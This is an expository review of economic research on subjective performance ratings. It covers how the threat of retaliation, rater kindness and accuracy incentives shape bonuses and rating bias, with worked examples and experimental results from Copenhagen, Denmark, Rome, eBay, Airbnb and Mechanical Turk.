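Suppose a successful review is worth £4 to the editor, and she chooses the best bonus she can credibly promise. The joint gain in the next table is the value of the work minus the writer's effort and the cost of disputes to both of them. The editor can set the fixed fee so that she keeps all of this gain.

| Cost of retaliation to the editor | Bonus she promises | Effort | Joint gain |
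|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £0.80 | 0.10 | £0.30 |
| £3 | £2.40 | 0.36 | £0.81 |
| £5 | £4.00 | 0.62 | £1.01 |
| £10 | £4.25 | 0.66 | £0.86 |
| £40 | £2.00 | 0.30 | £0.18 |

In the first three rows, she would like to promise more than the writer would believe. A costlier threat makes a larger promise believable, and the extra effort is worth more than the occasional dispute costs. The joint gain peaks when retaliation costs about £5.30. Just above that, a costlier threat still lets her promise more, but the disputes cost more than the extra effort is worth. From about £5.70, she can already promise as much as she wants, so further conflict only reduces the joint gain.

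Sebald and Walzl suggest that if a firm makes it easy for employees to contest ratings, they may believe its promises and work harder. In their model, the ideal employee retaliates readily but doesn't suffer much from a rating he finds insulting, since the firm has to compensate him for expected suffering. Both points apply only to work valuable enough to need a bonus larger than the firm could credibly promise without the threat of retaliation. For routine work, the firm does better with an employee who is less inclined to retaliate.

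When retaliation is very costly, more capable writers can lower the joint gain. Suppose a success is worth £11 in the £150 case. If the editor could be trusted to report honestly, raising κ from 80% to 90% would raise the joint gain from £0.28 to £0.36. But at the higher κ, an editor with a poor impression worries more that the writer did well and knows it, so she is more tempted to flatter him. The largest bonus she can credibly promise falls from £0.79 to £0.44, and the joint gain falls from £0.13 to £0.08.

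Agreement between the writer's impression and the rater's helps by making honest disputes rarer and making him more likely to notice a lie. If a success is worth £4 and retaliation costs £5, their joint gain is £0.72 when he always judges independently, £1.01 when he shares her impression half the time, and £1.28 when he always shares it. In that last case, the threat of a dispute keeps her honest even though disputes never happen, and they gain as much as they could if she were able to see and direct his effort.

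Sebald and Walzl take this as support for rating people on evidence that those people can also see, even if it reflects performance less accurately. For instance, an editor might rate a writer on readers' letters that they can both read, rather than on her own more accurate but private judgement.

A writer who is better at recognising a success on his own catches more lies but also disputes more honest mistakes, so the joint gain can rise or fall. In the same example, the joint gain is £0.96 if he never recognises a success on his own (*x* = 0), £1.01 at *x* = 0.6, and £0.87 if he always does.

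### Hurt pride or withheld money

Economists usually attribute retaliation to reciprocity, a willingness to give something up to reward kind treatment or punish unkind treatment. They often study it in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024) distinguishes two explanations for rejections. People may dislike unequal shares as such, especially when they get the smaller one. Or they may judge how kind the offer was from its consequences and the intentions behind it, and respond accordingly. Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of fairness is an example of the second explanation.

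Applying such a theory to a bonus means deciding what the writer thinks he is owed. Sonne and Sebald (2012), in *Personality and conflict in principal-agent relations based on subjective performance evaluations*, compare several answers. Suppose the contract promises £10 for good work and nothing extra for poor work. In the theories of Rabin (1993) and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), people feel entitled to the average of what they could have received, which is £5. Hart and Moore (2008) treat the contract as the reference point and assume people feel entitled to the best outcome it allows, which is £10.

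Neither answer, applied this way, depends on what the writer thinks of his own work. A writer who resents every unpaid bonus equally will do the same damage whether the review was good or bad. The editor then weighs the same bonus against the same damage in both cases, so unless the two are equal, she either always pays or never pays. Retaliation can make her rating informative only if the writer is more likely to retaliate after good work.

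Sonne and Sebald therefore assume that what the writer feels he is owed depends on his own impression of his work. If he thinks he did well, he feels entitled to the whole bonus. If he has doubts, he feels entitled to part of it, and to less when the editor is an expert. He retaliates harder the more money he feels she has withheld.

This changes the limits on what she can promise. Suppose a writer who thinks he did well does £*D* of damage for each £1 withheld, and a writer who doesn't think so does none. In the running example, the editor is honest after good work if 80% of *D* is at least 1, and after poor work if 3.5% of *D* is at most 1. She is therefore honest in both cases if *D* is between 1.25 and about 28, whatever the size of the bonus. In the model of hurt pride, the damage is the same for a £1 bonus as for a £100 one, so large promises fail sooner. Sonne and Sebald assume that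 damage eventually levels off, so very large promises fail in their model too.

But a larger bonus also makes disputes more bitter. When the writer is sensitive and the editor often misjudges good work, small bonuses may produce no effort, because the quarrels they would cause outweigh the money. A large enough bonus always produces effort, though it may cost the editor more than the work is worth.

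In their model, better information also does not always help. A principal may turn down perfect information about the agent's work even if it is free, because the agent is less upset by a poor rating from an expert, which weakens the threat of retaliation that would have kept the principal honest. When the project is worth little, closer agreement between the principal's and agent's impressions can also reduce their joint gain. This second result depends on the smallest credible bonus, which the paper overstates by leaving out failed projects. With the running example's numbers, its formula would put the chance that the writer thinks well of work the editor dislikes at 30% instead of 3.5%.

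In the model of Sebald and Walzl, by contrast, a poor rating hurts a writer's pride more if he thinks he did well. Such a writer is sure he is capable, because only capable writers succeed. He learns from the editor's poor rating that she now puts the chance that he is capable at 71%, below the 80% she would give a writer picked at random. A writer who thinks he did badly has already lowered his own estimate to 72%, so her rating barely differs from what he already believes.

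The two accounts make different predictions when pay is fixed. A poor rating then costs the agent no money, so he has no reason to retaliate under a theory based on money, but the rating may still hurt his pride. Sebald and Walzl present pride as an addition to the motives in the older theories. If both motives matter, part of the damage is fixed and part grows with the bonus.

### How much depends on the assumptions

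The model assumes that a writer never thinks well of a failed review, which keeps disputes after honest poor ratings down to 3.5%. This assumption seems unrealistic, because people are often vain about their work. If he wrongly thinks well of one failed review in five, he thinks well of 144 of the 680 reviews that the editor dislikes, or 21%. The bonus needed for the same effort then falls to £2.78, because failure now also leads to disputes, which effort helps him avoid. But the editor can credibly promise that bonus only if retaliation would cost her between about £3.50 and £13. Under the original assumption, the upper limit was £93.

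Sebald and Walzl expect mistaken good impressions to narrow the range in this way and make the relationship more likely to break down. They add that a writer who knows his judgement is unreliable may be slower to retaliate, which would reduce the danger of paying for everything but also weaken the threat that protects him.

A second assumption is that a writer who agrees that he did badly won't retaliate against a poor rating. But people may resent criticism even when they think it fair. If retaliation costs the editor £10 when the writer disagrees with a poor rating and £2 when he agrees, the smallest credible bonus rises from £0.35 to £2.28, mostly because he agrees with nearly all of her poor ratings. Mild resentment after every poor rating can therefore encourage flattery more than fierce resentment after a few.

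The contract also allows the editor to charge the writer for the commission. If a success is worth £4 and retaliation costs £10, the preferred bonus is £4.25 and the fixed fee is negative, so the writer pays the editor £0.86 before he starts. That payment is her whole profit, because the bonus and the disputes use up everything she expects to gain from the review. Few writers would accept such terms, and employees seldom pay to be hired.

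If the fee cannot fall below zero, she cuts the bonus to £2.20. The writer's effort halves to 0.33, and the joint gain falls from £0.86 to £0.65, of which he keeps £0.22. A smaller threat is enough to back a smaller bonus, so she stops benefiting from extra conflict once retaliation costs about £3, rather than the earlier £5.30. The case for encouraging employees to fight back is therefore weaker in jobs where the employer can't charge them up front.

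Both models cover a single encounter, and Sonne and Sebald identify repeated dealings as an open problem. An editor who will need the writer again already has a reason to pay him, so a weaker threat may be enough. The writer might retaliate over a small slight to gain a reputation for retaliating, or tolerate a serious one to keep the work. An editor who has learned his temper over a few reviews may stop hiring him, which removes the conflict but wastes his ability.

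The threat of retaliation can keep a rater honest when she pays the bonus herself, but it makes her lenient when someone else pays. Sebald and Walzl note that if the writer blames only the editor, an assistant who rates the review for the editor has nothing to gain by lying. If he blames the assistant as well, she will praise everything, because the bonus is not her money and she has only his anger to consider.

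Offering a prize to the best of several agents removes the temptation to give low ratings to save money, but Sebald and Walzl suspect that losing openly to a colleague may hurt more than a poor rating given in private. They add that an unconditional bonus might do better than any rating if the agent treats it as a gift and works harder in return.

### When inaccuracy itself is unwelcome

A rater may also be honest because she dislikes giving false ratings. In *Costs and benefits of discretion in performance evaluation and patterns of bias*, Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025) modelled a supervisor who pays the employee out of her own profit and has no retaliation to fear. Her impression *m* equals his effort plus luck, and his pay rises by *w* for each point of her rating. She can add or subtract points, but making a false report convincing takes work, and she is uneasy if the rating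 differs from *ê*, her estimate of his effort.

If *a* measures how strong that unease is, the number of points she adds is

−[*w* + 2*a*(*m* − *ê*)]/(1 + 2*a*).

The first term in the brackets comes from her wish to save money, and makes her under-rate him on average. The second comes from her wish to be accurate, which leads her to suspect luck and mark him down when her impression is better than she expected, and to mark him up when it is worse. In the paper's numerical example *a* is 0.3, so ratings vary only 62.5% as much as her impressions do. The employee knows she will discount good results, so he gains less from effort. He also suffers from being under-rated, and she has to pay him for that.

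The supervisor does better if she can commit in advance to a formula that turns achievements into a rating, for example by leaving the recording to software or to someone with no stake in the result. She then chooses a formula that over-rates the employee on average, because he enjoys a good rating and will accept a lower fixed wage in return. In the numerical example, his effort rises from 0.13 to 0.49, and the average rating goes from 0.17 below his true effort to 0.06 above it. Ratings vary as little as before.

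Lenient ratings are common in practice, so the paper suggests that firms may have found ways to bind their supervisors. It also offers a simpler explanation, which needs no advance commitment and fits ordinary management better. The leniency may come from supervisors who don't lose money when they pay their employees, since the empirical studies don't seem to separate them from supervisors who do.

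The employee in this model dislikes being under-rated but likes being over-rated. Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger acknowledge that undeserved praise can feel unfair and discourage people, but they assume that the career benefits outweigh this. If the employee instead minded being over-rated, a poor rating would be easier to give.

The editor who faces £150 of retaliation might also lose £3 whenever a writer receives praise he thinks he didn't earn, perhaps because he loses respect for her judgement and takes less trouble over her later requests. When her impression is poor, he agrees with her 96.5% of the time, so flattering him would now cost her £2.89 on average, on top of the bonus. The smallest credible bonus falls from £5.29 to £2.40, while the largest falls only from £120 to £119.40. If such praise also costs the writer £1 in embarrassment, the bonus he needs rises from £3.28 to £3.48,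 which the editor can now credibly promise even though the threat of retaliation is as severe as before.

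## Whether people punish low ratings, and what raters do about it

The models of retaliation assume that people will pay to punish a rater who rates their work lower than they do, even when the rating costs them no money. Sebald and Walzl tested this assumption in 2009 with 186 participants at a laboratory in Copenhagen and published the study as *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Reciprocity in Principal–Agent Relations* (2014). Their 2012 working paper describes the design and data in full.

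The participants worked in pairs, each with an agent and a principal. The agent clicked away boxes on a computer screen while the principal watched the same screen. Twenty screens appeared for a few seconds each, with 400 boxes in all. The principal earned between 200 and 600 points, depending on the share of boxes the agent cleared, but neither learned that share until the end. Each privately guessed which of five equal ranges the share fell in, such as 40–60%. The principal then sent the agent one of the same five ranges as a rating, which could differ from her private guess.

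In 42 pairs, the rating set the agent's pay, which ranged from 100 points for the lowest rating to 300 for the highest and came out of the principal's earnings. In the other 51 pairs, the agent got 200 points regardless of the rating. Every agent could cut the principal's earnings by up to 100 points, losing a quarter of a point for each point cut. The pair had no further dealings, so an agent who cared only about money would cut nothing.

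When the principal rated an agent's work below the agent's own view of it, the median cut was 40 points where the rating set pay and 30.5 points where pay was fixed. When the rating matched or exceeded the agent's own view, the median cut was zero in both versions. The fixed-pay version is the better test of hurt pride, because a low rating cost the agent no money. But its median of 30.5 comes from only six agents, since principals seldom gave low ratings when pay was fixed.

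The experiment also offers better evidence, because each agent stated before hearing the rating how much he would cut after each of the five possible ratings. In the fixed-pay version, 45 agents gave 102 answers about ratings lower than they gave themselves. For each rating, the table gives the median cut among agents who rated themselves higher, with the number of agents in brackets.

| Rating from the principal | Rating sets pay | Pay is fixed |
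|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 50 (42) | 30 (45) |
| 20–40% | 35 (28) | 10 (38) |
| 40–60% | 40 (13) | 15 (16) |
| 60–80% | 10 (1) | 1 (3) |

Among agents who rated themselves no higher than the principal did, the median cut was zero at every level. Envy can't explain this pattern. An agent with fixed pay who takes a high rating as a sign that he cleared many boxes should conclude that the principal earned a lot. If he were envious, he would then cut more after a high rating than after a low one.

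The fixed-pay result is still less secure than the paper suggests. The paper calls the difference significant at every level up to 60–80%, but only the comparison at 40–60% passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.019). The two lower levels narrowly miss it (p = 0.053 and 0.055). Agents also made some cut in nearly 30% of the cases where the rating was higher than their own view, so part of the punishment was not a response to feeling underrated. With fixed pay, they made a cut in 60% of the cases where the rating was lower than their own view.

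### What the principals did

Principals who had to pay for a high rating sent ratings that averaged 7.4 percentage points below their private opinion, while those who did not have to pay sent ratings that averaged 5.4 points above it. The statistical test shows that the two groups differed, but not that the second group's tendency to rate above their private opinion was more than chance. That tendency was clearest in the fastest sessions, where agents cleared only about a fifth of the boxes, but these sessions included just 12 pairs.

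The typical principal was honest in both versions, and the median gap between private opinion and rating was zero. Fear of punishment can't fully explain this. When the rating set the agent's pay, the median agent who thought he had cleared 40–60% of the boxes would deduct 10 points from the principal if she agreed with him and 50 points if she gave him the lowest rating. A principal who agreed with him but gave the lowest rating would therefore lose another 40 points to punishment but save 100 points in pay. For agents who placed themselves one step lower or higher, the extra punishment also offset less than half of what she would save.

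When pay was fixed, giving the highest possible rating would have cost the principals nothing and avoided most of the punishment, yet they added only a few points. Sebald and Walzl suggest that the principals disliked lying and so stayed near the truth. The agents retaliated in the circumstances the theory calls for, but too weakly to make a selfish principal honest, and much of the honesty came from the principals' own scruples.

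### A larger test, with rewards

In the summer of 2012, Bellemare and Sebald (2019), in *Self-Confidence and Reactions to Subjective Performance Evaluations*, gave the same clicking task to a much broader group. They worked with Denmark's statistical office to invite 18,000 people of working age by post, and analysed 833 pairs who completed the experiment online. Principals watched a video of the agent's clicking and rated it on a ten-step scale. Each agent went through both versions. In one, the rating set his pay, between 110 and 200 kroner, and in the other he got a fixed 150 kroner. He could reward the principal as well as punish her, by up to 100 kroner, and again paid a quarter of the amount himself.

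The table shows the average response in kroner, with punishments as negative numbers.

| Rating compared with the agent's own view | Rating sets pay | Pay is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 percentage points lower | −25.0 | −17.6 |
| 10 to 40 points lower | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| The same | +15.8 | +15.0 |
| 10 to 40 points higher | +15.6 | +10.9 |
| At least 50 points higher | +10.0 | +2.4 |

These figures support the Copenhagen finding in a much larger sample. Moving from an agreed rating to one at least 50 points too low changes the average response by 41 kroner when the rating sets pay and by 33 kroner, about four-fifths as much, when it doesn't. However, agents chose neither reward nor punishment in 43% of cases where the rating set pay and in 53% where it did not.

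Agents with fixed pay rewarded raters who agreed with their view of their own work more than raters who flattered them. This fits the suggestion that undeserved praise can be unwelcome. However, the flattered agents were somewhat different people from those whose raters agreed with them, because only an agent with a modest view of his work can receive a rating 50 points above it.

The possibility of a reward also gives the principal more reason to be honest. Suppose both sides think the agent cleared 50–60% of the boxes. Giving the lowest rating would save her 50 kroner in pay, but on average it would also replace a reward of 15.8 kroner with a punishment of 25, so she would lose about 41 of the 50 kroner she saved. When pay is fixed, she does best to rate honestly if she thinks the agent agrees with her. If she is unsure what he thinks, she should err on the high side, because a rating somewhat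 too high costs her about 4 kroner in lost reward, while one somewhat too low costs her 18.

In the larger experiment, principals on average reported their private opinion in both versions. In Copenhagen, they gave ratings below their private opinion when they had to pay and above it when they didn't. The reason for the different results is hard to identify because the experiments differed in their participants, their scale and the option to reward.

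The paper mainly studies confidence. Bellemare and Sebald knew how many boxes each agent had cleared, so they could estimate whether he overestimated or underestimated his work. In their statistical model, overconfident agents punish ratings below their own view but give little reward for ratings above it. Underconfident agents seldom punish and are more generous to a principal who rates them higher than they rate themselves. Whether a rating affected their pay made little difference to overconfident agents, but underconfident agents gave larger rewards when a high rating also raised their pay.

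If this is right, the threat of punishment that keeps raters honest is strongest from people who misjudge their own work. They punish accurate ratings as well as unfair ones, which encourages raters to flatter them. But the experiment did not make anyone overconfident, so people who overrate themselves may be quicker to punish for some other reason. The measure of confidence is also imperfect. The paper counts 46% of agents as overconfident in at least three of the four rounds and 40% as underconfident, yet it reports that agents underrated their performance more often than they overrated it.

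### When people respond by working less

Employees can rarely fine their managers, but they can put less effort into the job. *Bonus Payments and Reference Point Violations* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2015) studied managers in a large multinational company whose bonus system gave people a natural standard for a fair bonus. Managers whose bonus fell below that standard were less satisfied and then performed worse. The effects were smaller when the company did not tell managers where they stood relative to the standard.

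That last comparison matters because a manager with a low bonus may be a weaker manager, who would do worse next year whether or not he knew how his bonus compared. The comparison also complicates the case for rating people on evidence they can see for themselves, because people who know the standard for a fair bonus can more easily tell when theirs falls short.

Wrong ratings can also reduce effort when workers have nobody to be angry with. In *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016), 84 people in Rome counted the ones in tables of digits. After a ten-minute trial, each person could accept or refuse a further 40 minutes of counting for a bonus of €6.60, with a target set at 90% of their own earlier pace. A computer program acted as the supervisor, and everyone knew its error rates in advance.

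Under the fair contract, the program paid the bonus to everyone who met the target and nobody else. Under the severe contract, it wrongly withheld the bonus from 80% of those who met the target. Under the lenient contract, it wrongly paid the bonus to 80% of those who missed it. Each person decided about all three contracts before the program picked one to apply. Forty people had no base pay, and the other 44 received €5.28 whatever happened.

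| Contract | Chose to work, no base pay | Chose to work, €5.28 base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Severe | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| Lenient | 62.5% | 70.5% |

In both flawed contracts, working raises the chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, from 0% to 20% in the severe one and from 80% to 100% in the lenient one, so the average gain from working is €1.32 in each. Marchegiani and colleagues explain the difference by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People compare what they get with what they expected. Working creates a risk of disappointment under the severe contract, because the bonus becomes possible but not certain, and removes that risk under the lenient contract, because the bonus becomes certain.

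If a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain, working under the severe contract is worth

€1.32 − (λ − 1) × 0.2 × 0.8 × €6.60,

and under the lenient contract the minus sign after €1.32 becomes a plus. With λ = 2, a common estimate, working is worth €0.26 under the severe contract and €2.38 under the lenient one. The paper acknowledges other explanations. Someone who works under the severe contract and gets nothing will regret the effort, and people may also think it less unfair to be overpaid than to be cheated. A separate measure of each person's attitude to risk did not predict who chose to work.

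Marchegiani and colleagues conclude that a supervisor who must err should err on the lenient side. But both kinds of error reduced effort compared with accurate ratings. The lenient contract is also more expensive. With no base pay, it would cost an average of about €6.11 for each person offered it, compared with about €0.43 for the severe one. It attracts nearly twice as many workers for about fourteen times the money, so it suits a supervisor who wants effort and isn't paying for it better than it suits the firm. The paper also cites Bol's 2011 study of a large Dutch bank, which found that lenient ratings may improve performance to some extent.

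### Retaliation and generosity in online markets

Buyers and sellers on eBay originally rated each other in public. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate against a negative one, so disappointed buyers had reason to stay silent. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, examined feedback patterns on eBay and other sites, then tested two remedies in the laboratory. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted them, and the other let buyers add ratings that sellers could not answer. Reducing the scope for retaliation led to more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

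Airbnb, a site for renting homes and rooms, tried the first remedy on its users. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, compared users whose reviews appeared at once with users whose reviews stayed hidden until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. Hiding reviews led people to write more of them, partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written. It also reduced retaliation and the exchange of favours, which lowered ratings, but it did not measurably improve the quality of guests and hosts.

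Fear of a bad rating in return explains less of the rise in ratings on the online labour market studied in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022). Employers there rate freelance workers on a five-star scale, and the average rating rose by more than a star over about a decade. Better work and changes in who used the site could not explain the whole rise. The site then asked employers for a second rating that workers would not see, and employers were more candid in these private ratings. Later, the site began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that a worker could not easily tell who had given a low one. The private ratings then started to rise as well.

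Filippas and colleagues attribute rating inflation to employers' reluctance to harm workers. As high ratings become normal, a four-star rating hurts a worker more, so considerate employers give five stars, which raises the norm further.

### Fear, kindness or indifference

Raters may be generous because they fear the rated person, because they want to be kind, or because they don't care enough to form an opinion and a high rating needs no explanation. Field studies of firms rarely separate these motives. Sebald and Walzl cite a call-centre study by Breuer and colleagues in which supervisors gave more inflated ratings in small teams and after repeated contact. A supervisor who knows her staff well may like them more, but she also has more to fear from their resentment. Sebald and Walzl also cite a laboratory study by Berger and colleagues, in which raters gave more favourable ratings when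 they could choose them freely than when they had to rank a team. Any of the three motives could explain that result.

Fear, kindness and indifference call for different remedies. Hiding who gave a rating removes much of the fear, but a kind rater is still as reluctant to make someone lose a job. Keeping the rating from affecting the person's prospects makes it easier for a kind rater to be honest, but then the rating no longer motivates the person being rated. Neither remedy gives an indifferent rater a reason to look at the work. The freelance employers' candour in private suggests that many had formed an opinion and were withholding it, but this is weak evidence about raters who must judge hundreds of items a day.

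The size of the retaliation threat is also uncertain because the laboratory stakes were small. The median cut of 40 points in Copenhagen cost the principal about €1.90 and the agent less than 50 cents. An employee who retaliates may risk his job, and a poor rating may cost him a large part of his year's pay. Retaliation that comes mainly from hurt pride may be too weak to make an employer keep a promise of several thousand euros.

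## When a biased rating still carries information

Fear of retaliation and reluctance to hurt people both raise ratings above what raters believe, but someone who knows about this bias can often correct for it. Suppose a supervisor marks workers out of 100 and always adds 8 points to her honest opinion. An employer who knows this reads her 58 as a 50 and loses no information. Now suppose half of all supervisors add 16 points and the other half add none. Ratings are still 8 points too high on average, but a 58 from an unfamiliar supervisor could reflect an honest opinion of either 42 or 58. Subtracting 8 gives 50, which is wrong in both cases.

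Leniency is the amount by which a rating exceeds the rater's own best estimate. It usually increases the rating's error, which is the gap between the rating and true performance. But it doesn't necessarily reduce the rating's informativeness, which is how well a reader who knows the usual biases can predict performance from it. On a scale with enough points, leniency makes a rating less informative only when it varies in ways the reader can't predict. The difference between error and informativeness matters to a firm that uses ratings to decide whom to promote, because the firm doesn't have to take them at face value.

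### What makes a rater lenient

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, modelled a supervisor who likes some workers more than others. She privately sees how well a worker did and reports on it to the firm, which uses her report to set his pay and decide whether another job would suit him better. She cares about his pay as well as her own, so £1 for him is worth £*h* to her, where *h* is positive for a worker she likes and negative for one she dislikes. The firm also has its own information about the worker, and it cuts the supervisor's pay in proportion to the square of the gap between her report and that information.

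Because the penalty grows with the square of her exaggeration, each further point adds more to the penalty than the last, and she stops when the next point would add more than it is worth to her. The resulting bias equals *h* times the effect of each rating point on the worker's pay, divided by the severity of the penalty, so she distorts her report more when more money depends on it.

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, developed this model to include raters who want to be accurate for their own reasons and workers who enjoy a high rating for its own sake. In their version,

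rating = best estimate + *h*(*b* + *v*)/(*m* + *i*).

Here *b* is the worker's bonus per rating point and *v* is what a point is worth to him apart from the money. The strength of the rater's pay for accuracy is *m*, and the strength of her own wish to be accurate is *i*. Kusterer and Sliwka treat *h* as a general concern for workers, which is positive for most people, rather than a liking for particular workers.

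The best estimate lies between what the rater saw and the average for all workers, because an unusually good week is partly luck. If λ is the reliability of what she saw, on a scale from 0 to 1, she gives it a weight of λ and the average a weight of 1 − λ. With an average of 42 and a λ of 0.5, the best estimate for a worker who appears to deserve 60 is 51.

Prendergast and Topel argue that a firm shouldn't make the penalty for inaccurate ratings as severe as possible, because supervisors enjoy the power to reward people and will accept lower pay for a job that offers it. If the only harm from favouritism is that it makes workers' pay riskier, a firm that chooses the best penalty should give workers the same incentives as it would without favouritism. It pays workers extra for the risk but recovers the money by paying supervisors less. This result assumes that supervisors give up pay equal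 to the full value they place on their power, and it can fail if they dislike risk or if the penalty also has to motivate them to watch the work closely.

To impose a penalty, the firm also needs something to compare the rating with. When nobody learns how good the work was, the firm can only penalise ratings that disagree with its own information. In the model, the supervisor then bases her rating on her best guess of what the firm knows.

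### How much information survives

A common measure of informativeness is *R*², the share of the variation in performance that a reader can predict from the ratings. It is 0 if the ratings are useless and 1 if they reveal performance exactly. Let σ² be the variance of performance across workers and *B* the variance of leniency across raters. *B* is zero if all raters add the same number of points.

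A rater's best estimates have a variance of λσ², which is smaller than σ² because she discounts whatever may be luck. If leniency is unrelated to performance, ratings have a variance of λσ² + *B*. The covariance of ratings with performance is λσ², since leniency contributes nothing to it. *R*² is the square of the covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

*R*² = (λσ²)²/[σ²(λσ² + *B*)] = λ/(1 + *B*/(λσ²)).

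Suppose σ² = 240, so that a typical worker is about 15 points from the average, and λ = 0.5. If all raters are equally lenient, *B* is 0 and *R*² is 0.50, whether each rater adds nothing, 8 points or 30. If *B* is 100, meaning that raters' leniency typically differs from the average by about 10 points, *R*² falls to 0.5/(1 + 100/120), or about 0.27. The reader's typical prediction error then rises from 11 points to 13, compared with 15.5 for someone who has no ratings.

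The reader also has to discount differences in ratings. When *B* is 100, a rating one point higher indicates performance only 120/220, or about 0.55, points higher, because some of the highest ratings come from the most generous raters.

In the formula for leniency, *B* equals the variance of *h* times the square of (*b* + *v*)/(*m* + *i*). If workers care only about the money, so that *v* is zero, halving the bonus cuts *B* from 100 to 25 and raises *R*² from 0.27 to 0.41. Doubling the bonus raises *B* to 400 and lowers *R*² to 0.12. A small bonus therefore does little harm to the ratings, while a large one can make them nearly useless. Doubling the rater's total concern for accuracy, *m* + *i*, has the same effect as halving the bonus.

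Prendergast and Topel apply the same reasoning to prejudice. If all supervisors under-rate women by the same amount, a firm that knows the amount and wants to correct the ratings can add it back. If some supervisors are prejudiced and the firm doesn't know which, women's ratings carry less information than men's. Prendergast and Topel predict that a firm harmed by favouritism will rely less on supervisors' opinions of women and more on objective measures. They cite a 1990 study by Goldin, who found that women work in occupations that rely more heavily on such measures.

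### Compressed ratings and coarse scales

Ratings are compressed if they vary less than the performance they describe. In the example with no variation in leniency, ratings are compressed, with a variance of 120 against 240 for performance, but they contain everything the raters know. When *B* is 100, the variance of ratings rises to 220, close to that of performance, but *R*² is only 0.27. A firm that judges ratings by their spread could therefore prefer the less informative ones.

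Compression can still do harm indirectly. If the best estimate moves by only half a point for each point of observed performance, the firm has to pay twice as much per rating point to give workers the same incentive. Prendergast and Topel point out that this higher pay makes supervisors distort ratings more. In the example, doubling the bonus per point would multiply *B* by four.

Even a perfectly predictable bias destroys information if the scale has only a few grades. Prendergast and Topel mention this in a footnote about supervisors who can only call a worker "good" or "bad". Suppose a supervisor says "good" whenever her best estimate of a worker's performance, plus her leniency, is above the average. The table uses the same values, σ² = 240 and λ = 0.5, and assumes every supervisor is equally lenient.

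| Leniency of every supervisor | Share of workers called "good" | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.32 |
| 8 points | 77% | 0.26 |
| 20 points | 97% | 0.09 |

If a rating is a word like "good", the reader can't correct for bias by subtracting 20 points. A longer scale has the same problem once ratings cluster at the top, as happened on one online labour market where employers came to give almost everyone five stars. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite the drug company Merck, which in the 1980s had thirteen grades but gave the vast majority of employees one of the top five. Over 70% of them shared three grades.

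### An experiment with 780 workers

Kusterer and Sliwka tested their model in November 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each of 780 workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, on ten pages with time limits of 17 to 25 seconds. The average worker got 42.5% right, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

Another group of participants acted as supervisors, and each rated one worker from 0 to 100. The supervisor saw the worker's score on either one or four of the ten pages, chosen at random, along with the distribution of all workers' performance. In four of the six treatments, the worker earned a bonus of 2 cents per rating point, paid by the experimenters, not the supervisor. In three treatments, the supervisor also had a reason to be accurate, because her $4 fee fell by 0.04 cents times the square of her error. An error of 10 points cost her 4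 cents, and an error of 50 points cost her $1.

We can use the model to gauge how strong these incentives were. Suppose a supervisor values a dollar for the worker as much as 20 cents for herself, and cares about accuracy only because she is paid for it. Each point she adds to the rating is worth 0.4 cents to her. Once the rating is *L* points too high, adding another point costs her 0.08 × *L* cents, so she stops at 5 points too high, where the cost equals the gain.

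Each treatment had 130 workers, and their average performance was between 42.2 and 42.8 in all six. The variance of performance was about 242.

| Worker's bonus | Accuracy pay | Pages seen | Average rating | Variance of ratings | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 43.2 | 638 | 0.180 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 51.5 | 633 | 0.075 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.6 | 427 | 0.120 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 46.7 | 551 | 0.134 |
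| Yes | No | 4 | 50.4 | 562 | 0.168 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 45.6 | 445 | 0.264 |

Supervisors showed little leniency when nothing depended on the rating. Linking a bonus for the worker to the rating raised ratings by 8.3 points and lowered *R*² from 0.180 to 0.075. Accuracy pay removed about two-thirds of the leniency that the bonus caused. Among supervisors who saw similar pages, the bonus raised ratings by 9.6 points without accuracy pay and by 3.0 points with it, although the difference between the two effects is significant only at the 10% level.

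When supervisors saw four pages instead of one, *R*² rose from 0.075 to 0.168 without accuracy pay, and from 0.134 to 0.264 with it. They also relied more on the worker's observed score. An extra point in that score added 0.72 points to the rating when they saw four pages and 0.49 when they saw one.

In the experiment, the ratings were inaccurate but still carried information. Their average squared error in the first treatment was about 543, while an employer who ignored them and assumed that every worker was average would have had an average squared error of about 242. Even in the best treatment, the figure for the ratings was about 360, so an employer would have done better to ignore them than to take them at face value. But an employer who discounted them properly could still learn something. In the first treatment, this meant treating a rating 10 points above average as a sign that the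 worker was 2.6 points better than average.

Several results don't fit the model well. Kusterer and Sliwka's regressions imply that a single page had a reliability of about 0.5. With no bonus and almost no leniency, *R*² should therefore have been close to 0.5, but it was 0.180. Supervisors who saw the same score must have disagreed widely for reasons other than generosity, such as haste or confusion. In the model, a bonus also makes ratings less informative by making them vary more. But without accuracy pay, the bonus lowered *R*² while leaving the variance of ratings almost unchanged, and with accuracy pay, it raised the variance from 427 to 551 without lowering *R*². Finally, the model predicts that accuracy pay raises *R*² when there is no bonus, but *R*² was 0.120 with accuracy pay and 0.180 without it.

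Chance may explain some of this. Kusterer and Sliwka report the *R*² values descriptively, without testing the differences between them. A standard test for comparing two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.17 for the fall from 0.180 to 0.075. Neither increase from showing more pages would be significant at the usual 5% level by itself.

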